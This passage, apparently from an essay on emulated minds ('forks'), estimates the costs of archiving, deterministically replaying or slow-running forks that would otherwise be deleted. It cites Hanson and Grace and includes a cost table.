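Amazon's cloud company, AWS, charges about $1 per terabyte per month for its cheapest archive storage. Archiving a 100-terabyte fork therefore costs about $1,200 a year, slightly more than the $1,000 its half hour of work costs on the middle estimate of computing costs. The table uses the same estimates.

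| Method | Forks | Cost of the work | Archiving all forks for a year | Running all forks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a million cases | 1,000,000 | $1 billion | $1.2 billion | $17.5 trillion |
| Dividing one question over six levels | 19,531 | $20 million | $23 million | $340 billion |
| Recording a thousand readers | 1,000 | $1 million | $1.2 million | $17.5 billion |
| One trial with 390 pairs | 780 | $780,000 | $940,000 | $13.7 billion |
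| A year of reflection by 100 forks | 100 | $1.8 billion | $120,000 | $1.8 billion |

Archiving only the forks who refuse deletion would be much cheaper. If 1% of the million judges refused, storing them would cost $12 million a year. To fund this permanently, the operator would have to invest $400 million, or $40,000 per stored fork, at a 3% annual return after inflation. Falling storage prices would reduce that amount. Hiring biological experts would cost less than the forks' work alone, with no storage to fund afterwards.

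If the software is deterministic, the operator could save the starting snapshot once and record only what each fork saw and heard. Running the half hour again would restore the fork's final state. If each record took 10 megabytes, storing a million of them would cost about $10 a month, and restoring one fork would cost about $1,000. But a fork who fears deletion may not accept this as survival, and restoring the fork would mean putting someone through the same half hour again.

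Retired forks could also run slowly. Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that computing costs fall in proportion to speed until memory becomes the main expense. At a thousandth of ordinary speed, computing for a million forks would cost $17.5 billion a year, and each fork would experience about nine hours that year. Hanson's middle estimate for the slowest speed worth using is one ten-billionth of human speed. A fork at that speed would experience a thousand years as about three seconds, and Grace remarks that immortality at such speeds would closely resemble dying.
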